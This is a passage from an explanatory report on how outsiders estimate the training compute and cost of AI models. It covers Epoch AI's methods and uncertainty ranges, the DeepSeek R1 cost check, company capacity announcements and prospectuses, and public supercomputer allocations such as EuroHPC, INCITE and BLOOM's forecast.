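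Where a developer has published enough for both the second and third methods, readers can check one against the other. Meta published GPU-hours as well as parameters and tokens for Llama 2 70B. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at about 40 per cent of peak, and counting the arithmetic gives 8.4 × 10²³, about 9 per cent more.

Chips do not always reach the 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed that is usually assumed. DeepSeek reported in its V3 paper that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and that its 2,048 H800 chips needed 3.7 days for each trillion. Epoch AI (2025) calculated from this that the run took about 55 days and 2.66 million GPU-hours. The parameters and tokens imply about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chips achieved about 23 per cent of their peak. An estimate based on the hardware and the usual assumption would have overstated the compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

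Epoch AI attributes the low speed to traffic between chips, which is heavy because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token's data has to go to eight experts, most of which are on other chips. In a deliberately pessimistic calculation, one part of that traffic would have taken 11 days. DeepSeek reduced the delay by doing arithmetic while data was in transit and by placing experts that are often used together on nearby chips.

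Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence label, which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the range for each label at an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold.

| Label | Margin either way | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | Only the chips' share of peak speed is a guess |
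| Likely | 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | The number format is also unknown |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Chips and training time come from second-hand reports |

The top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because OpenAI published neither the hardware nor the training time and Epoch had to rely on second-hand reporting. Even a confident estimate is too imprecise to show whether a model close to a legal threshold has crossed it.

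For closed models, the researchers have to estimate the inputs too. The estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 chips for GPT-4.5 came partly from satellite images. To calculate the cost, Epoch AI also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying all the low figures gives about $130 million, and all the high ones about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be near either end, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction.

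Epoch AI's researchers deal with this by simulation. For their study of spending on final runs, Denain and Wu gave each uncertain input a range of possible values, weighted by plausibility. A computer then picked a value for each input at random, calculated the total cost, and repeated this 50,000 times. The median result is the best estimate, and the spread of results shows how uncertain it is.

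Within each round, Denain and Wu used the same chip price and the same share of peak speed for all the models. They reasoned that both values depend mostly on the market and the period, so an error for one model would probably apply to all of them. Separate values for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the total look more certain than it is.

Simulation does not help much when inputs are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model, ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu put the cost of Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. They thought this was reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue and companies tend to spend more on training their most important products.

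Estimates have also become harder to make for the newest closed models. Epoch AI says in a note to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on them after early 2025. It can sometimes rank models by training compute without knowing the exact amounts. In a 2025 article, it judged that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute to train than GPT-5, although the exact numbers were uncertain.

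The growth of reinforcement learning described earlier is part of the difficulty. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so outsiders could safely leave post-training out of their estimates. Now they need details of post-training that developers rarely publish.

### Testing an estimate

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 provides a rare test of this kind of estimate. The company released it in January 2025 with a paper that described the training but not its cost. Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek was understating what it spent on its models, and Epoch AI estimated R1's training cost to check.

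R1 started from V3, so Epoch AI estimated only the cost of the additional training, most of which was reinforcement learning. It found from charts in the paper that there were about 8,000 training steps and that the model's answers averaged about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI assumed the same numbers as in an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each.

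That makes about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed 8 operations per active parameter for each token, 4 to write it and 4 to learn from it. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, the total is about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as they had in pre-training.

Epoch AI then checked the $1 million result against DeepSeek's prices. At the discounted price DeepSeek was charging customers, generating 2 trillion tokens would have cost about $600,000. This is consistent with the result once the cost of training on the tokens is included.

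R1 went through a second round of reinforcement learning, which could have doubled the cost, while a smaller batch of questions could have halved it. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of $1 million, which it judged about equally likely to be too high or too low. It named the number of questions and answers as its biggest source of uncertainty.

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplementary material gives the cost of training R1 as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. CTV News reported that DeepSeek had used 512 H800 chips, and that the company had not previously published an estimate of R1's training cost.

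Epoch AI's figure was therefore about 3.4 times too high, which is slightly outside the margin it allows for a confident estimate but well inside the margin for a likely one. This is quite good for a figure based on charts and borrowed settings. It was also accurate enough to support Epoch AI's conclusion that R1's additional training cost much less than V3's pre-training, since DeepSeek's figure makes the difference even larger.

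Nobody outside DeepSeek has audited its $294,000 figure, so the test shows only how close the estimate came to the company's own accounts. DeepSeek had also published most of the inputs to the estimate. Estimates for GPT-4.5 or o3 rely on much less published information, so one success with a well-documented model is weak evidence of their accuracy. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check them.

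### How much of the compute goes into final runs

A compute figure for a final training run, whether published by the developer or estimated by outsiders, leaves out the experiments that came first. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over slightly later 12-month periods.

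The calculation divides one uncertain number by another. For the two Chinese companies, the total comes from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each model the companies released, assuming about three months between paying for the compute and releasing the model.

Epoch AI had to guess part of OpenAI's total. The leaked documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research compute $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7 per cent. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the share would be 12 per cent. In each case,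 the final runs account for a small part of the total.

Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside providers, so its true spending was higher and the final runs' share lower. Denain and Wu left out any models that the companies sold directly to customers without a public release. Including them could raise the share, though Denain and Wu doubt that this matters much.

The two companies that gave the transparency index full compute figures provide a partial check, because they also broke down their costs. IBM reported $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for experiments to choose the training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training with its experiments. The final pre-training run was 20 per cent of the total. Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run, which would put IBM's share between 20 and 40 per cent. That is higher than their figures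 for OpenAI and Z.ai, and possibly higher than MiniMax's, but still a minority of the total.

Writer's figures look very different. It reported about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development, which Wan and colleagues interpret as roughly 80 per cent of the spending going to the final run. Writer may have counted differently, for example by including the compute for experiments in the $6 million. A smaller company may also be able to avoid many experiments by copying methods that others have already tested.

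Denain and Wu considered the same explanation for the differences among their three companies. If companies can learn from those ahead of them, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. They say that three uncertain data points cannot settle the question, and that their main obstacle is finding reliable spending figures. Their best source so far has been documents for share sales, and in March 2026 they hoped that listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would soon provide more.

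## What do companies announce before they train?

AI developers often announce years ahead how much computing power they plan to buy, but seldom what any one training run will need. They do so in posts and interviews about particular models, in targets for total capacity, in deals with suppliers, and in the documents companies must publish before they sell shares.

### Models named in advance

In April 2026 Elon Musk announced that seven models were in training at Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of his company xAI, and that the largest would have 10 trillion parameters. xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February. The largest model was to be Grok 5, the next major version of xAI's chatbot. *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company MindStudio, called the accompanying timetable the most specific Musk had ever published.

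The list counts as advance disclosure because Musk gave the sizes while the models were still in training, which developers rarely do. Outsiders can also use the sizes to roughly estimate some requirements. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 160 terabytes of memory in training, which would fill 2,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. One full checkpoint would be about 120 terabytes.

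The list is much less helpful for estimating compute, because Musk did not say how many tokens Grok 5 would train on or how many of its parameters would be active for each token. If it trains on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4 did, the run needs about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with every parameter active, or about 10²⁶ with only 5 per cent active.

According to ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI*, Musk planned to release Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion parameters, in early May, and Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion, three weeks later. The timetable proved unreliable.

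| Model | What Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, 1.5 trillion parameters | Release in late May | In use by mid-July |
| A model with 2 trillion parameters | Not on the April list | Close to the end of its initial training in July |
| Grok 5, 10 trillion parameters | In training in April | Apparently still unreleased in November |

The July information comes from a reply Musk posted on X, as reported in Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). The International Business Times UK reported in November that Musk expected Grok 5 to overtake a rival's model within two or three months. A reader who had used the April list to prepare for a 10-trillion-parameter model would therefore have been at least half a year early and would have missed the 2-trillion-parameter one.

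Version numbers are not a reliable guide to size. Musk planned to release Grok 4.6 in August with 1.5 trillion parameters, the same as Grok 4.5, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). The improvements were to come from better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both part of post-training. Parameter counts don't show how much compute post-training will take.

SpaceX was vaguer about the same model in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. Willison (2026) quotes a passage confirming that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 in May. But *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) quotes the model's size only as "multiple trillions of parameters", which could mean 2 trillion or 10 trillion. Investors can sue over false statements in a US prospectus, which may be why SpaceX did not repeat Musk's figure.

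### Capacity targets and what became of them

OpenAI's best-known target was 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in the United States by 2029. In April 2026 the company announced that it had already reached that target. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had contracted for 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon.

Most of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI announced must still have been contracted but not built, because by its own account it had only 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The announcement shows that suppliers had agreed to provide the power, but not that OpenAI could train anything with it yet.

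Over the same period, OpenAI turned down an expansion of its Texas site, paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs, and dropped one in Norway. All three were part of Stargate, which it had announced in early 2025 as a $500 billion building programme with Oracle and SoftBank. The British and Norwegian sites would not have counted towards a target for the United States, so OpenAI could meet that target while the wider programme lost sites.

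The figure of 1.9 gigawatts comes from an OpenAI memo that Bloomberg obtained. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI used it to compare itself with Anthropic, which OpenAI estimated had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. It concluded that its lead was "materially ahead and widening".

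The two forecasts are for dates about three years apart, so a reader cannot tell which company will be ahead at either date without OpenAI's figure for 2027 or Anthropic's for 2030. Tangermann also notes that OpenAI's plan to spend $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030 is less than half of what it originally promised. He cites reports that about half of the data centres due to open in the United States face delays or cancellation, so other companies' targets probably deserve caution too.

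In August 2026 SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of compute, and Musk said it would have closer to 10 than 5 by the end of 2027, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* (2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on 20 October the company raised the target for that date to 13 gigawatts or more. Neither target can be checked against the outcome until the end of 2027.

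In January 2026, xAI said that Colossus 2 was a gigawatt site. Four months later, SpaceX's prospectus put the combined capacity of Colossus 2 and the older Colossus at about 1 gigawatt, so Colossus 2 alone must have had less. Epoch AI estimated in September that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power, the power available to its computers.

By September, then, the claim was roughly true, and with cooling and other equipment included, the whole site may well have drawn more than a gigawatt. But xAI had made the claim about eight months earlier and presented it as already true. That made the figure misleading for anyone estimating what a training run in early 2026 could have used.

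Different ways of measuring power cause confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* warns that a site with a rated power of 1.4 gigawatts provides far less than 1.4 gigawatts of computing. Companies seldom say whether a target refers to a site's rated power, the power that reaches the computers, or the contracted power.

Chip counts can also mix installed and planned chips. ITPUB reports 550,000 NVIDIA chips at Colossus 2 as if all of them were in place. The Decoder, using SpaceX's filings, gives a similar total of about 540,000 for the current and planned Colossus sites together, but SpaceX still planned to add at least 220,000 of those.

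### Deals with suppliers

Contracts for chips and memory might seem a better guide, because a company has to order specific quantities. Memory is the only requirement that suppliers have announced separately. In October 2025, the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent with OpenAI to supply DRAM for Stargate. DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and manufacturers stack it to make the fast memory beside AI chips. OpenAI gave a target of 900,000 wafer starts a month, meaning 900,000 silicon discs entering production, each of which is cut into many chips.

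A letter of intent generally does not bind either side to buy or sell. The target is also a production rate for a whole building programme, and OpenAI did not say how much of the memory would go into chips for training and how much into chips for answering users' questions. The announcement was probably useful to anyone planning a memory factory, but readers could not tell from it how much memory OpenAI's next model would need.

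Most buyers get their memory as part of a larger machine. SpaceX's agreement to rent computing power to Google covers "approximately 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs, memory, and other related components" (quoted in Robonomics, 2026, *SpaceX*). Outsiders who know the type of chip can estimate the memory, because manufacturers publish how much comes with each one.

A site's total memory still reveals little about a training run. SpaceX's older Colossus equipment includes about 100,000 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Together they hold about 8,000 terabytes, 50 times the 160 terabytes that a 10-trillion-parameter model would need by the rule above. Developers buy that many chips mainly for their speed, and the memory comes with them. The total therefore shows only the largest model a site could hold, which at most sites is far larger than any model anyone is likely to train there.

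Storage is almost absent from these deals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists nine large agreements that Anthropic described to investors, worth roughly $782 billion to $807 billion in total. They cover Google's own AI chips, Amazon's cloud services, NVIDIA and AMD hardware, and rented data-centre capacity. None is for memory or disks alone. Some of the cloud contracts may include disks, but the amounts are not public.

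Announced chip deals are also hard to add up. By The Decoder's count, OpenAI has announced 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, at least 10 of NVIDIA chips and about 2 of Amazon's. That makes at least 18 gigawatts, well above the 10-gigawatt target. A chip deal and a data-centre deal can describe the same future capacity, because the chips have to go into a building, so adding the two could count it twice.

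### What investors learn

Denain and Wu hoped that share listings by three companies would bring better spending figures, and two of the three have since published a prospectus. On 20 May, SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company lists. Anthropic filed its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI submitted a draft to the regulator confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026), so the public has not seen it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company will not list this year.

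Anthropic's filing contains the largest set of advance figures so far, though its total took two weeks to settle. The first version left the total blank, and journalists who added up the individual deals got very different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated $542 billion to $567 billion, well below the Tom's Hardware total. An amended version on 2 November gave $895.4 billion for purchases and leases (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). By 10 November the figure was $900.9 billion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

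Nearly all of that money is for compute and infrastructure, but only $70.7 billion, about 8 per cent, is due in the year to September 2027. About half is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and some payments run until 2045. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) write in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion is either conditional, for example on a supplier's financing, or covered by a right to end the contract. For example, either side can leave SpaceX's deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

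The filing is least informative about how Anthropic will use the compute. Anthropic describes it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it is divided between training, research and customers. The filing also gives no gigawatt figures. Some of Anthropic's earlier announcements were in gigawatts, including up to 5 from Amazon, so readers cannot easily match them with the filing's dollar amounts.

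The accounts do allow an estimate of Anthropic's past compute use. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving free users cost at most $640 million more. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

Outsiders can estimate more only by borrowing figures from other companies. If final training runs took the same share of Anthropic's research spending as Denain and Wu found elsewhere, 9.6 to 22.6 per cent, they would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months. This estimate is very rough, because the $5.93 billion in research spending includes staff using Claude for everyday work, and there is no strong reason to think that Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI or MiniMax does. It would also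 cover every model from that period, but not the next one.

Converting dollars into chip time adds another large error. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for its 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5. Newer chips do more work in an hour and Google's price includes other equipment, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, a billion dollars buys about 87 million GPU-hours at Google's price and 667 million at Epoch AI's lowest.

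SpaceX disclosed about 1 gigawatt of working capacity in its prospectus but not how much of it was in use, as The Innovation Attorney (2026) noted. It also removed at least one detail before publication. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft gave the construction cost of the first two groups of machines at Colossus 2 as $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the usual figure. With that number, outsiders could have estimated power capacity from SpaceX's spending on buildings much more accurately. Companies must tell investors what matters to the value of their shares, but they have some freedom to decide what that includes.

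### Why capacity does not give the size of a run

An outsider who knew a site's exact capacity could not calculate the compute of a training run there from that alone. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Even if its chips reached 35 per cent of their peak speed, as Meta's did for Llama 3.1, the compute of a run would depend on how many of them it used and for how long.

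| Share of the site | Length of the run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 30 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Half | 90 days | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| All of it | 90 days | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The largest figure is thirty times the smallest, and none of the three cases is unreasonable. The parameter count for Grok 5 does not narrow the range much. If all 10 trillion parameters were active, a run on 33 trillion tokens would take half the site about 88 days. If only 5 per cent were active, the same run would take a tenth of the site about 22 days.

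The first unknown is how much of the site its owner uses. Robonomics estimates that customers have leased about 40 per cent of the chips at Colossus 2. One of those customers is Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites. An observer who assigned all of Colossus 2 to xAI's next model would therefore count chips that Anthropic was using to train or run Claude.

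These shares can change within a few months because the notice periods are short. If SpaceX ended a lease, it could use the chips for its own training runs, and if Anthropic left, SpaceX might need another customer. The site's capacity would be the same in either case.

The owner also divides its own share among several jobs. Musk listed seven models in training at Colossus 2 at once. A company can also spread its work over many sites. Anthropic uses chips from four designers through several cloud providers, and software controls where each job runs, so no single site or contract corresponds to its next model.

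Even the number of chips is uncertain before a site is built. The Decoder calculated that SpaceX's 10-gigawatt target would take well over a million of NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin chips, and more than two million if the company used only Rubin chips for the expansion. SpaceX had not said what share of the expansion would use them.

Data and storage requirements cannot be calculated from a capacity figure in gigawatts, which is compatible with any amount of training text and any number of checkpoints. At best, capacity sets an upper limit on the compute of one run, and the run may use far less.

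### Who the announcements are for

Companies rarely explain why they publish a target, so their reasons can only be inferred from the timing and the audience. The clearest reason is to appeal to investors. Musk gave SpaceX's staff the 10-gigawatt target in August, after the company had lost nearly $570 billion in market value in less than two months. He added that each watt would bring in $30 to $50 a year, which implies annual revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion.

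Renting out compute gives SpaceX a second reason to advertise its capacity. Its AI division, which includes X, had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and about $1.52 billion of that came from renting compute to one customer, probably Anthropic. SpaceX benefits when potential customers know how much compute it will have available.

Suppliers need firm commitments well in advance. Anthropic attributes some of its recent revenue growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Cape Fear Advisors notes that some of Anthropic's future capacity depends on suppliers that have yet to raise money for it and will borrow against their contracts with Anthropic. A large public commitment can therefore help get the data centre built. Lenders want to know how much Anthropic will pay and for how long, but they do not need to know which model will run there.

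Suppliers may learn more about a company's compute requirements than the public does. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, could learn about its requirements and use that knowledge in their own strategies. Anthropic thus treats its requirements as sensitive, but it publishes the value of its contracts.

OpenAI's memo looks like an attempt to influence how people compare it with Anthropic. It went out just after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI argued that the gap in capacity mattered because "compute is now a product constraint". Anthropic replied by pointing to its latest deal with Broadcom and Google, which it called its largest compute commitment so far. Neither company gave details of a model in this exchange.

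Announcing capacity figures may also help companies recruit researchers, who want chips for their experiments. Musk chose a staff meeting to repeat the claim that SpaceX had built the world's most powerful training clusters. The evidence for this motive is weaker than for the others, because the speech would also have reached investors within hours.

A bigger number is better for all these audiences, which probably explains why most of the errors described above are too optimistic. OpenAI counted contracts as capacity, xAI called Colossus 2 a gigawatt site months too early, and Musk gave release dates that were too soon. An announced figure is better read as closer to a ceiling than to a best estimate, at least until the company has built what it describes.

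## Do publicly funded projects forecast their needs in the open?

Research groups that train models on public supercomputers have to apply for machine time and justify the amount, so a written forecast exists before the run. Reviewers see this forecast, but the public usually sees only the size of the award and a short summary of the plan.

### What applicants have to estimate

Many of Europe's largest supercomputers come under the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys them together with member states. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is its current call for AI research. It had six cut-off dates in 2026, and successful applicants get six months of access, starting within a month of a cut-off.

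Applicants ask for time in node-hours. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and it usually holds several AI chips. *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, lists awards of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours under this call. On MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, which has four chips per node, the upper figure is 360,000 GPU-hours. Meta used about 85 times as many for Llama 3.1 405B.

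According to a University of Stuttgart guide to EuroHPC proposals, applicants need to know how well their program runs on many nodes and how much data the nodes will exchange. They also estimate how much main memory, chip memory and disk space they will use, and how fast data must move. Proposals are usually about ten pages long.

The rules for reviewing them are clearest in the call's predecessor, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024). Staff at the site hosting the machine checked whether the plan was technically feasible and could reject it. Two independent experts then scored it from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total. Those that passed received machine time in order of arrival until it ran out.

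That call set a fixed allocation for each machine. A project on Leonardo in Italy got 50,000 node-hours, and one on LUMI in Finland got 35,000. Applicants had to fit their plans to these amounts, so the awards do not show how much they would otherwise have requested.

The main American programme, INCITE, asks for more. It is run by the US Department of Energy's leadership computing centres and allocates up to 60 per cent of the available time on Frontier and Aurora, two of the country's largest machines. According to INCITE (2026), a separate Department of Energy competition allocates another 30 per cent, and the centres' directors distribute the last 10 per cent.

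INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* sets out the rules for 2027, when most awards should be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. In a table, applicants list the node-hours each milestone needs, the temporary disk and long-term archive space in terabytes, how long they will need the space, and the start and end dates. Anyone who expects to need more than a petabyte of temporary space must justify it separately.

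Applicants also have to show measurements of how their program speeds up as they add nodes. The measurements should come from the program they will use and include the time it spends reading and writing data. Groups without measurements can first apply for a small amount of computing time to make them. INCITE applications should also include a separate estimate of the compute for development work.

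| | EuroHPC AI calls | INCITE |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Node-hours | Node-hours for each milestone |
| **Memory** | Main memory and chip memory | A description of memory needs, for AI proposals |
| **Storage** | Disk space | Temporary and archive space in terabytes, with dates |
| **Data movement** | Traffic between nodes, and bandwidth | Amount, size and speed of reading and writing |
| **Reviewers** | Staff at the host site and outside experts | A scientific panel and technical reviewers |
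| **Public record** | Award, machine, dates and a summary; under the 2024 rules, possibly a final report | Winning projects and their node-hours |

Proposals generally stay private. Under the 2024 European rules, each team had to submit a final report within three months of finishing, or it could lose the chance of future awards. EuroHPC JU could publish that report no sooner than a year after the allocation ended.

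### What the award notices reveal

EuroHPC JU keeps a public list of about 475 entries, most of them short descriptions of projects in fields from weather forecasting to nuclear physics. Some entries for language models contain enough detail for a rough estimate of the training run.

EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* describes an award of 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5, from May 2024 to April 2025. The team planned to train a 180-billion-parameter model on the 24 official EU languages. AI Sweden's *EuroLingua-GPT* gives the same award as 8.8 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. If the chips reached 35 per cent of their peak speed, as Meta's did, the award would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly above the EU's threshold and enough to train the planned model on roughly 10 trillion tokens.

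The final run was almost certainly meant to be smaller than that, because the award also had to cover studies of data quality, scaling laws and fine-tuning. The notice does not divide the hours among these uses and gives no figures for tokens, memory or storage.

A second notice, EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models*, is much more detailed but harder to interpret. It covers 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo for a model with 27 billion parameters. The developers planned to divide the training data into pieces of about 10 million tokens and go through each piece five times. They give the size of the new data as "20B", apparently 20 billion tokens.

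By the usual formula, this would take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 48,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips running at 30 per cent of their peak. But Leonardo has four chips per node, so the award comes to 2.4 million GPU-hours, fifty times as much. The plan involves repeated rounds of training, but the notice does not give their number. Fifty rounds would account for the difference, as would a large amount of data omitted from the summary. Outsiders can't tell from the notice which explanation is right, but they can use it to ask, much as Belfield hoped officials would.

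The clearest case of advance disclosure came in December 2025. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open models for all the official EU languages, announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines. It planned to use them mainly to prepare for its largest models, partly by experimenting on smaller ones. It announced this before those models existed, but did not give their sizes or break down the hours.

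OpenEuroLLM received its computing time through "strategic access" rather than the calls above. According to a presentation by the WLCG, the network of computing centres that processes data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the European Commission or EuroHPC's governing board awards this access top-down, and it can cover up to 10 per cent of capacity. The presentation describes the evaluation as political, whereas ordinary large awards need technical and scientific evaluations. If that still holds, the largest public awards for AI may get the least outside review of their forecasts.

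### BLOOM: a forecast that can be checked

The international research project BigScience trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022 on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. BLOOM is small and weak by today's standards, but it is one of the few large models with both a detailed forecast and a matching result on record.

According to BigScience's *Short history*, the founders applied for 5 million hours of computing in February 2021, before the project had grown into an international one. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the detailed plan for the final run. By then the project had exclusive use of 52 nodes, each with eight A100 chips, for 18 weeks. The team kept four nodes in reserve in case others failed, which left 384 chips and 1,161,216 GPU-hours.

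From there they worked out the size of the model:

1. They assumed that each chip would do 100 trillion useful operations a second, which gave a total of about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. They lowered this to 3.9 × 10²³ to allow for breakdowns and slow periods. They call this a margin of about 10 per cent, though it is closer to 7.
3. Their scaling law, similar to the one Kaplan and colleagues had found, pointed to 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. They decided on 300 billion to 400 billion tokens instead, so that the less common languages would have enough text.
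4. With that much text, the budget allowed a model of 160 billion to 200 billion parameters. They tested 20 designs in that range for speed and memory use, and chose one that needed 59 of the 80 gigabytes on each chip.

Hoffmann and colleagues published a newer scaling law during the work on BLOOM, and it would have suggested 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues say they would have struggled to follow it because they did not have enough good multilingual text, so data as well as compute limited the plan.

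The results are in the model's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), and in figures from GENCI, the public body that owns Jean Zay.

| | Forecast | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips in use** | 384 | 384 |
| **Time** | Up to 18 weeks | About 3.5 months |
| **Chip time** | 1,161,216 GPU-hours | 1,082,990 GPU-hours |
| **Speed per chip** | 150 trillion operations a second | 156 trillion operations a second |

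The run used about 7 per cent less time than budgeted, and the chips were 4 per cent faster than expected. This is a very close match, but the team knew the budget first and designed a run to fill it, so it does not prove that they could predict what a model needs. It mainly shows that they predicted the machine's speed well and lost little time to failures.

The forecast speed in the table is 150 trillion operations a second, while the first step above uses 100 trillion for the same chips. The lower figure includes only the arithmetic in the usual formula, and the higher one also includes extra work, such as recomputing intermediate results to save memory. Le Scao and colleagues point out that nobody measures FLOP directly and that papers estimate it in very different ways. A developer near a compute threshold could therefore fall above or below it depending on the method.

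### Where BLOOM's record runs out

GENCI also announced that training had taken "the equivalent of 5 million hours of computation". That is the amount BigScience had asked for in 2021 and nearly five times the reported hours. GENCI may have been describing the whole project, or giving the figure in hours on a slower type of chip.

The first explanation is only partly convincing. *BLOOM* estimates that the final run caused about 37 per cent of the project's emissions. If emissions were proportional to chip time, the whole project would have used about 2.9 million A100 GPU-hours. That is well short of 5 million, although the emissions estimate may be incomplete.

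The team's account of the hardware also doesn't say how much storage there was. It describes a mixture of flash and hard disks, shared with all the machine's other users. The training text came to about 1.6 terabytes and a single full checkpoint, by the usual rule, to about 2.1 terabytes, so the total depended mostly on how many checkpoints the team kept.

The public also gained less from the best-documented forecast of a large training run because it came out after the run. Le Scao and colleagues published their paper in October 2022, about three months after the model's release. BigScience was unusually open and made its weekly meeting notes available, so people who followed the project closely probably knew the outline earlier.

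### Apertus: a known run without a known request

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the public model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That implies about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly sixteen times BLOOM's compute but below the EU's threshold.

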